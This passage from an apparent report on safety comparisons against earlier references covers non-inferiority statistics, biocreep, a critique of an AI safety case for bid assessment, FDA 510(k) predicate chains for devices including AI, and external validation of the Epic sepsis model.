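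Analysts can set a in advance by judging how well the old study matches the new one, and then report whether the conclusion changes at other values. This is simple, but the discount stays the same even when the old and new results conflict. Suppose the tester can still run the old chatbot 300 times under the new conditions, and it fails 15 times, or 5%. With a = 0.3, the combined data are 21 failures in 600, or 3.5%, which matches neither result. If the new conditions have raised the rate to 5%, the reference is too low, and a successor that is just as safe as the old chatbot will look worse than it is. If the new conditions had made failures rarer, the reference would be too high, and a worse successor could pass.

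The analyst can instead use the data to set a, for example by choosing the value that makes the fresh results most probable. Assuming all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, that value is about 0.05 here. The old runs then count as 1 failure in 50, and the combined rate is 4.6%. This works for a large conflict between the old and fresh results, but smaller conflicts are hard to detect. If the old chatbot had failed 9 times in the 300 fresh runs, or 3%, its failure rate would have risen by the entire margin. Yet that result would be almost as probable with a = 1, which counts the old runs in full, as with a = 0.4.

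Neither version helps much when the predecessor can no longer be run. With no fresh runs to compare with the old ones, the tester has to choose the discount, a, by judgement alone. The tester should do so before seeing the new model's score, because afterwards it is easy to find a discount that gives the desired answer.

### How many runs the comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model is less than 1 point worse than a predecessor that fails 2% of the time. The developer uses the usual one-sided 2.5% error and wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing if the two models are equally safe. With p for the failure rate and δ for the margin, the number of runs for each model is:

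$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{10.5 \times 0.0392}{0.0001} \approx 4{,}100$$

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the new model's true rate. At 1.5%, about 1,600 runs per model would be enough. At 2.5%, which is still within the margin, the developer would need about 18,500.

If the predecessor has only 1,000 old runs and nobody can rerun it, more runs of the new model help less and less:

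| Runs of the new model | Power |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% |
| 4,100 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 58% |
| Unlimited | 62% |

The limit comes from the old result, whose standard error stays at 0.44 points however precisely the developer measures the new model. Even with unlimited new runs, the developer needs about 2,060 runs of the predecessor to reach 90% power. It is therefore worth running a model many more times before withdrawing it.

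These figures also assume perfect constancy. At a = 0.3, the 1,000 old runs count as 300, and the margin of error from the old result alone grows to 1.6 points. That is larger than the whole margin, so a new model measured at exactly 2.0% would fail no matter how many times the developer ran it.

Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of runs considerably. Some prompts are difficult for any model, and if both models fail on the same ones, those failures cancel out in the comparison. What remains is the proportion of prompts on which the two outcomes differ, D in the first section's notation. If both models have the same failure rate, the number of prompts is:

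$$n = \frac{10.5 \times D}{\delta^2}$$

If the models fail independently, D is 3.9% and the developer still needs about 4,100 prompts. If half of each model's failures are on prompts where the other also fails, D is 2% and about 2,100 prompts are enough. If four fifths are shared, about 840 are enough. Successive versions often share much of their training, so substantial overlap is plausible, but the developer should measure it in a pilot test.

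Pairing can also work with old data, as long as the logs record the outcome for each prompt. The developer runs the new model on the same 1,000 prompts. Those new runs alone give power of roughly 61% if half the failures are shared and roughly 94% if four fifths are, compared with 36% in the table. A log that records only the total, 20 failures in 1,000, can't be used this way. Pairing also doesn't correct for a change of harness or judge between the old runs and the new ones.

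### Drift

With a rolling reference, where each version of a model is compared with the one before it, small declines within the margin can add up. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and the original model has a failure rate of 2%. If each of the next five versions is 1 point worse than the last, all five stay within the margin, but the fifth fails 7% of the time, three and a half times as often as the original.

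The 7% is a worst case. With a proper non-inferiority test, a version that is a full percentage point worse passes only 2.5% of the time, so five such passes in a row would be extremely unlikely. Smaller declines pass more often. With 4,100 runs per model, a version that fails 2.5% of the time passes about a third of tests against a predecessor that fails 2% of the time. If the developer looks only at the observed failure rates, a version that is a full point worse passes about half the time.

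Drug researchers call this biocreep, and most of what they know about it comes from simulations. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of 11 trials, repeating each series 1,000 times, to count how often a series led to the approval of a drug with almost no benefit. The first trial compared a drug with placebo, and each of the next ten compared a new drug with an approved one. A new drug had to preserve half of the control's effect, and usually became the next control if its estimated effect was larger.

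When each drug's effect stayed constant, this was rare, happening in 6.0% of series even in the worst setting. They then broke the constancy assumption by supposing that the drugs worked only in some patients, whose share of the trial population fell from 95% to 45% over the series. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16.3% of series, and a harmful one in up to 4.9%. Larger trials reduced the problem but did not remove it.

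Errors in the reference led to far more approvals of ineffective drugs. When the analysis ignored the uncertainty in the control's estimated effect, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 48% of series. The series with these approvals also tended to start with a higher estimate of the first drug's effect, and that error carried through every later trial. Even with the correct analysis, ineffective drugs were approved in 23% of series in one setting where new drugs resembled the latest standard instead of coming from a fixed range. AI models are usually closer to this case, since developers often build a new version from the last one.

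*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) reached a more worrying conclusion, that the risk may be great even when constancy holds. The two studies define harm differently. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted drugs that were little or no better than placebo, while the later study counted drugs that lost too much of the control's benefit, such as an antibiotic for pneumonia that is meaningfully worse than the best one available. The later definition suits AI better, because a rise in a chatbot's failure rate from 2% to 7% matters to its users even though the chatbot is still far safer than one without safety training.

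Real trials provide less direct evidence. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins from 174 trials and simulated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the control. The median was 56%, so passing did not ensure that a treatment was at least as good as the control. But this figure depends on their assumption that 69% of new treatments are worse before testing, and it includes treatments that are only slightly worse. When they assumed 50%, the average chance that a passing treatment was worse was 36%. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about heart stents and valves when companies test each generation only against the previous one.

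The main remedy is to compare every version with the same fixed reference. If every version has to stay within 1 point of the original 2%, the version at 4% is over the limit, although it is only 1 point worse than its predecessor. Unlike the railway rule on additionality, a fixed reference never restarts the count. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends that a trial network use one high-quality comparator throughout. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, proposes tying margins at least partly to the reference drug's original placebo-controlled trials. When all the candidates exist at once, researchers can avoid the chain of comparisons by testing them in a single trial. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this with several lengths of treatment, so that no shortened course becomes the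 reference for an even shorter one.

The 2015 simulation study recommends using the best available treatment, which is not always the oldest, as the control. If a later chatbot reaches 1%, a reference fixed at 2% would let the next version lose all of that improvement and more. A developer could keep the original limit and also compare each version with the safest one so far.

### An AI safety case that claims "no worse"

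*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies non-inferiority reasoning to an AI system that helps a government assess bids for contracts. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Two human reviewers normally score each bid, but in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. Bids have no objectively correct scores, so the researchers compared how consistent the two pairs of reviewers were.

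Both pairs independently assessed the same 200 synthetic cases under the same protocol. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% for the two humans and 2.8% for the human and the AI, a difference of −0.2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse and slightly better. One strength of the design is that the shared cases and protocol allow a comparison that doesn't rely on old results. Another is that the team did not train the AI on past decisions, which would have inflated its agreement with people.

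The difference of −0.2 points is much too small to show an improvement. It's unclear how the percentages were calculated, since 2.8% of 200 cases is 5.6 cases. They may be averages over several scores per bid. If each case was scored once as consistent or inconsistent, and the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to +3.1 points. Both pairs assessed the same cases, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval. But on these figures, the AI could plausibly double the rate of inconsistency.

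Lee and colleagues set the tolerance at 5%. If this is a margin on the difference, the result passes, because 3.1 is below 5. But the AI process could then have an inconsistency of 8%, well over twice the human rate, and still count as no worse. With a margin of 1 point and 90% power, the study would have needed about 6,100 cases for each pair, or fewer with pairing.

The paper also describes the tolerance in a way that suggests a different test. In its account of the evidence, the observed difference is 2.8%, which is the AI process's own rate of inconsistency. If 5% is a ceiling on that rate, the requirement is absolute and no longer depends on the human pair. The upper end of the 95% interval for 2.8% of 200 cases is about 6%, so the data would fail this version of the requirement even though they pass the other.

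The safety case's claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one is also much broader than this result. Consistency is evidence of reliability, but two reviewers can agree because they share a bias, and an AI that copied a human reviewer's prejudices would score well. The team also measured fairness and the quality of the written justifications, which need their own margins. A low rate of disagreement also doesn't show that the cases were hard enough to expose a poor reviewer. Adding a deliberately careless reviewer would test that, as a placebo group does in a drug trial. The −0.2 points supports the narrow claim that replacing one reviewer did not greatly increase inconsistency on these synthetic cases.

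Lee and colleagues also offer a template for system updates, in which a new version passes if it shows "no statistically significant degradation" from the last. An inconclusive result is therefore a pass, whereas in a drug trial it is a failure. If the old version fails 2% of the time and the new one fails 5% of the time, a test with 200 runs of each would show no significant degradation about six times out of ten.

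## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

FDA requires less evidence for many medical devices than for drugs. A company often needs neither a clinical trial nor a margin if it can show that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. FDA then clears the new device for sale under section 510(k) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The main alternative is premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison. Most of the highest-risk devices (class III) need this approval.

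The 510(k) route dates from 28 May 1976, when Congress set up the present system of device regulation. Devices already on sale became the first predicates, and a device that FDA clears can serve as the predicate for a later one. Some chains of predicates therefore begin with a product that FDA never reviewed before it went on sale.

### The test for substantial equivalence

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the test as a series of decisions:

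1. The predicate must be legally on the market.
2. Both devices must have the same intended use.
3. If they also have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".
5. The company must then test the effects of the differences by acceptable methods, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

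In one of FDA's examples, a company wants to sell a knee implant with coating X, and its predicate is a knee implant with coating A. The two implants have the same intended use but different technology. FDA would ask the same questions about either coating (whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how the implant is fixed in place), so the company can go on to testing. It can use test methods from a hip implant that already has coating X, although the hip implant can't be its predicate.

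A laser for dissecting embryos fails at step 4 if its predicate is a mechanical tool. Heat from the laser could harm the embryo, a risk nobody had to consider when assessing the mechanical tool. The company would have to seek premarket approval or, if the risk is low enough, use De Novo, a route for new types of device with no valid predicate.

Step 4 concerns the kind of risk, not its size. An artificial joint that sheds twice as much debris as its predicate raises the same safety question as the predicate did, so the difference has to be assessed from the data at step 5. Differences in technology are common, but FDA rarely rejects a device at step 4. Only about 10% of rejections are due to a new intended use, so much depends on the data.

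The law requires FDA to ask for no more data than it needs. FDA first considers whether a description of the device is enough, then considers laboratory tests, then animal studies, and usually clinical data from patients last. In 2014 its main device office requested clinical data for less than 10% of submissions. It usually did so because the device was meant for a new group of patients or a new setting, differed significantly in technology from the earlier device, or would be used in ways that laboratory tests couldn't reproduce. FDA's guidance sets no general margin for how close a new device must come to the earlier one to count as "as safe and effective", and the amount of data required depends on the product.

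The predicate also determines much of what the company has to test. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate establishes the new device's class, the special controls that apply (extra requirements for that type of device) and the information needed to show equivalence. The company proposes the predicate, subject to FDA's acceptance, and so has some influence over its own safety test requirements.

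A railway's reference system must be proven in use and still good enough for approval today. A predicate only has to be legally on the market. The law rules out a device that FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. But manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so a device with a recall can remain a valid predicate. The ban also applies only to new comparisons and does not withdraw clearances that already rest on the faulty device. (The EU's code for general-purpose AI has its own rule on when a model stops being a valid reference, covered in a later section.)

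### How a fault can pass down a chain

Suppose mesh A, a surgical implant that supports weak tissue, went on sale before 1976. Mesh B has thinner threads than A, and its maker shows that it is just as strong. Mesh C has larger pores than B, and its maker shows that it is as strong as B. Nobody has to compare C with A, so small losses can add up, as they do with any rolling reference. Even without drift, if A's material slowly hardens inside the body, B and C can match their predicates perfectly and have the same fault.

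*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced real chains of this kind through FDA's public records. It found 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Mersilene Mesh, on sale before 1976, had 183, and two meshes cleared in 1992 had 167 and 162. The public evidence for these 11 ancestors was thin:

| Ancestor meshes | Public evidence of safety and effectiveness |
|---|---|
| 2 on sale before 1976 | None on FDA's website |
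| 6 cleared later | No summary in FDA's database |
| 3 cleared later | Summaries that mention laboratory tests but give no details or results |

None of the 11 had any public clinical data. FDA may still have seen some, since a company can file a short statement in place of a summary. FDA could also have asked for new data on any later device in the chain. But doctors and rival companies can't check whether the first comparison was supported by any evidence.

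The best-known failures linked to this route are hip implants in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. *FDA Issues Guidance on Substantial Equivalence*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, cites them as a case where people did not fully appreciate the differences between successive 510(k) devices. According to *Living with a recalled implant*, about 93,000 patients received one such implant, DePuy's Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), between July 2003 and its recall in August 2010. That figure is worldwide, so it does not measure the harm done by FDA's clearances.

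Wear between the two metal surfaces released particles containing cobalt and chromium. Some implants came loose, and some patients developed inflamed masses in the surrounding tissue. *Framing the failure of medical implants* notes that the joint could be failing in patients who felt no pain, which only became clear from blood tests. A short comparison with an older hip could easily have missed this, especially if it measured only strength or comfort. Australia's national joint registry first warned about the ASR in 2007, four years after its launch. Until then, another company looking for a predicate would have had little reason to avoid it.

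### What recall figures can show

Critics of the 510(k) route often point to recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of earlier research, describes a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of the 113 most serious US device recalls from 2005 to 2009. Eighty of these recalls (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k). Thirteen of the 80 involved class III devices, which are supposed to need premarket approval.

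The 71% is hard to interpret without knowing how many devices took each route. The same review gives figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. From 2003 to 2007, FDA cleared about 12,100 submissions through 510(k) and approved about 840 applications through premarket approval, including changes to devices it had already approved. The 510(k) route therefore accounted for about 94% of the authorisations, compared with 71% of the serious recalls. The recall and authorisation figures don't cover exactly the same period, but on these numbers 510(k) devices had fewer serious recalls than their share of authorisations would predict.

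Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, found the same pattern in 28,556 devices. Although 97% of the recalled devices came through 510(k), devices with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices. For high-risk recalls, the hazard ratio was 7.3. FDA reserves premarket approval for devices that are more dangerous to begin with, so the higher recall rates don't show that the stricter review works badly.

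*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA* reports the opposite result for 20 companies responsible for most recalls. They had 1,461 recalls for 8,202 devices cleared through 510(k) (17.8%) and 121 for 7,789 devices with premarket approval (1.6%). The count of 7,789 looks too high, because the whole industry submitted only 217 original applications for premarket approval in the five years the Accountability Office examined. Most of the 7,789 were probably changes to approved devices, and counting each change as another device would make the recall rate for devices with premarket approval look much lower than it is.

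These figures don't show whether devices inherit faults from their predicates. To test that, researchers have to compare devices whose predicates were recalled with devices whose predicates weren't. Even a large difference could have another cause. Suppose half of all devices are infusion pumps, 20% of which are recalled, and half are bandages, 2% of which are recalled, and every device has a predicate of its own type. Even if no device inherits a fault, 18% of devices with a recalled predicate will be recalled, compared with 10% of the others, because nine out of ten devices with a recalled predicate are pumps.

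Comparing pumps only with pumps would solve that problem but leave others. A company that uses its own earlier device as the predicate may have poor quality control across its products. After one recall, the company and FDA may also look harder for problems in similar devices. And many recalls have nothing to do with the predicate, because a new device can inherit a design from it but not a packaging error. The knee study reports that 33% of orthopaedic recalls from 2015 to 2019 were due to packaging errors, 24% to manufacturing errors and 24% to flawed designs. The best evidence that a problem was inherited would be the same design fault in both devices.

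### Predicates for AI-enabled devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices in the US take the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 devices up to 2023, of which 668 (96.7%) took this route, 20 went through De Novo and three had premarket approval. Public documents described some kind of study for only 368 of the devices, and a randomised trial for six.

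*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the predicates of the 155 AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024. Most of the devices, 126, relied on a single predicate. The 155 devices had 141 different main predicates, of which 137 had also been cleared through 510(k) and the other four had come through De Novo, the pathway for devices with no predicate. So nearly all the main predicates had themselves been compared with an earlier device, and the evidence for the first device in the chain may be several steps back.

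Of the 141 predicates, 50 did not use AI. Whether an AI device compared with one of these passes step 4 depends on how broadly the reviewer words the question. "Is the measurement accurate?" applies to programs with or without AI, so the company can go on to step 5. "Is it still accurate on patients unlike those in the training data?" may apply only to the program with AI, in which case the device may need a different route.

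Some predicates were also very new. Fourteen supported more than one device in 2024, and the median time between their clearance and their reuse was 1.4 years. The ASR had been on sale for more than twice that long when the Australian registry warned about it. Software faults may show up sooner than wear in a joint, but only if somebody compares the software's output with what later happened to the patient.

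Two new devices can also differ from each other even when each is equivalent to its own predicate. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* makes this point about AI programs that measure fatty deposits in the heart's arteries. Two of these programs can give different results for the same patient, and a doctor who changes programs could mistake that difference for a change in the disease.

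### The case for the route, and FDA's advice on choosing predicates

Speed and cost are the main arguments for 510(k). MedTech Dive reports that FDA has committed to cutting the total time to a decision from 128 calendar days in 2023 to 112 in 2027. Requiring a trial long enough to show how an implant wears over several years would delay every small improvement to the implant. Trials also might not have prevented the serious recalls, because they may have been too small to detect the malfunctions, according to the review that describes Zuckerman's study.

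Supporters can also point to low recall rates. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 197 of 3,194 devices (6.2%) cleared between 2008 and 2023 were recalled. Only 11 (0.3% of the total) had recalls in the most serious class. But a recall requires someone to notice the problem and act on it, so the ASR would have counted as a device without a recall for its first seven years on the market.

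FDA has tried to steer companies towards better predicates. In 2018 it considered publishing a list of devices cleared by comparison with older predicates, starting with predicates more than ten years old. It dropped the focus on age after public comments. As it explains in FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), an old implant may have years of reassuring data, while newer software may have better protection against hackers. The draft instead recommends that companies choose a predicate that:

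- FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- has performed as safely as expected, or better, since it went on sale;
- has no unresolved safety problem related to its use or design;
- has had no design-related recall.

If no valid predicate meets all four recommendations, the company should explain how its own device deals with the known problem. The recommendations would help companies avoid a faulty predicate once its faults are public. They would help less with the meshes, because they cover only the predicate and not the chain of earlier devices it was compared with. A new mesh with a clean record could still have been cleared through a chain that includes a device with no public evidence behind it.

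The law firm Covington warned in *Concerns for 510(k) Sponsors After FDA Proposes Major Shift* (2023) that the draft would drastically change how companies identify predicates. FDA maintains that the draft would not change the legal standard. Both can be right, because a company could face the same five steps with fewer predicates to choose from.

FDA has been slow to finalize its draft predicate guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the "Under Construction" list, which covers documents the agency will develop as resources permit and ranks below its two lists of planned publications. In December 2025, RAPS reported that industry groups wanted FDA to withdraw its three 510(k) drafts, which they considered too broad and in conflict with other guidance. FDA aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of public comments, which for this one would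 be around December 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and a first draft on generative AI. Even a final version of the predicate guidance would not be binding, so a company could still choose a predicate with a design-related recall if the law allowed it.

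## A sepsis model whose earlier results did not hold in a new hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse when researchers at the University of Michigan checked it on their own patients than it had in its developer's tests. Hospitals had installed the same software the developer tested, so the drop could not be due to a new design, as it might be when a medical device does worse than its predicate.

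Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. Epic Systems sells electronic record software that serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its sepsis model uses these records to score each hospital patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose, staff get an alert.

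Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals. Epic, sometimes with researchers from other health systems, had reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as area under the curve (AUC), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

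The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, but the figures that matter most to staff do. These are sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert, and positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct.

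### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. They used an alert threshold of 6, which was already in use at Michigan's hospital and is within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

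The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

An alert is most useful when doctors would otherwise have acted too late. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who did not get antibiotics before onset or within three hours after it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which Epic used this number in its defence, saying the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a real benefit, but there was only one such patient for every 38 with an alert.

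The published figures also show that the model was nearly twice as likely to flag patients whom doctors treated in time, who didn't need the alert, as those they treated late. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, so about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about 21% of the patients treated late and 39% of those treated in time.

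### Why an unchanged model can score differently

Part of the reason is the mix of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the first version in the background at four US health systems, using the same definition of sepsis and counting method at each. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The formula was fixed, so the difference must come from the patients and how each hospital treats them and records their care. An earlier study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

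The AUC also depends on how easy the patients are to tell apart. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US. The model had an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and few of those patients looked septic. A hospital with many such visits will get a higher AUC from the same model, even if the model is no better at the difficult cases.

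The definition of sepsis matters too. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so cases that no doctor recognised did not count as failures. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

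Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition alone can change the result. They compared the same model's scores for the same 198,494 encounters with three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

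A developer could honestly report any of these three figures, and a hospital that used a different definition would conclude that the model had improved or worsened.

Researchers also have to decide which predictions to count. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tried three cut-offs on 77,582 stays at Michigan, using the first version and the same threshold of 6:

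| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the first row, high scores count in the model's favor even if they came after the patient already had sepsis. The second row corresponds to the 2021 test. In the third, 5% of alerts were correct and 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so staff would have done about as well by picking patients at random.

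The first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score could rise, and the model would seem to predict sepsis that the doctor already suspected. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. They looked for orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a doctor had acted. In 85% of sepsis stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

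The model also has less information early in a stay, so leakage doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If that 0.09 drop is due to predicting earlier, leakage accounts for roughly the other 0.06 of the Epic model's drop.

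The length of the prediction window can change sensitivity just as much. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of the model in two Houston emergency departments. The model's sensitivity was 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert and about 42% over the whole hospital stay, but half of the alerts counted in the 42% came after sepsis had begun.

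### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected in 2021 that Michigan's threshold was too low. The company said that it would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at Michigan's.

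The company also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. After the 2024 study, a spokesperson pointed to organisations that had reported better outcomes in practice, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A model with a mediocre AUC could still save lives if its alerts made staff more careful. But Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the model improved outcomes. That study compared patients before and after the alerts began and relied on billing codes, so any extra attention to mild cases could have made the death rate look lower.

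Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a more flexible type of model, trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at the same four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To make the results comparable, the researchers found the threshold at each site that would catch 60% of cases:

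| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version is clearly better. It outperformed the first at every site and lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors acted. The improvement should be measured against the first version's results on the same encounters, which ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, rather than against the 0.63 from 2021, because the 2021 study covered only admitted patients and used a different definition of sepsis.

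Given the last row of the table, a hospital would see lower sensitivity in practice. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest gives a usable warning for only about 42% of all cases.

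The alerts were also live during this study. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count as evidence of infection under Sepsis-3, and so make the prediction more likely to be scored as correct. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which is reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff, and their AUC of 0.89 is within the same range. Accuracy did not fall when they counted only predictions made before antibiotics or blood cultures, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test.

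*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports a less favourable result. They tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged once per stay, by its highest score. Patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. When the model was judged hour by hour on whether it could identify patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, its AUC was 0.62, and it gave 24 false alerts for every correct one. The AUC fell to 0.53 if staff muted each alert for eight hours, probably because muting early false alarms also silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

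Even a correct alert may come too late. In a survey in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At the four health systems, the median warning before onset ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but a hospital should measure warning time from when its own doctors act rather than from the Sepsis-3 onset.

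### What one hospital can take from another

Earlier results are most useful as a list of failures to look for. A hospital that has read the Michigan studies would check three things that a developer's AUC would not show: whether the model is less accurate before doctors have acted, how many patients never get a usable score, and how many alerts each nurse would receive.

Earlier results also provide a plausible range for a new hospital's result. The second version's AUC per stay, with sepsis defined by Sepsis-3, now ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 across the six health systems with available results. If these six were a random sample, a seventh system's AUC would have a 95% chance of falling between about 0.77 and 0.98. A hospital that measures an AUC of 0.65 should first check that it has connected the model's inputs correctly.

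The alert threshold doesn't transfer, even between hospitals that look alike. Michigan's and Oregon's data each came from a single large academic centre, so the two hospitals might well pass a test like the railway's similarity conditions. Yet Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Oregon needed 29 to catch the same share of cases. If Michigan had copied Oregon's threshold, it would have unknowingly missed more patients than planned.

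Another hospital's result can help plan the local test. Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of 60% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of sepsis cases it needs is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 370$$

Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of Michigan's encounters, so Michigan would need about 9,000 encounters, or roughly five weeks of patients. MetroHealth's rate was 1.8%, so it would need almost 21,000 encounters, or eleven weeks. A hospital should use its own sepsis rate to calculate how many encounters it needs. If MetroHealth had stopped at 9,000, it would have had about 160 cases and a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points.

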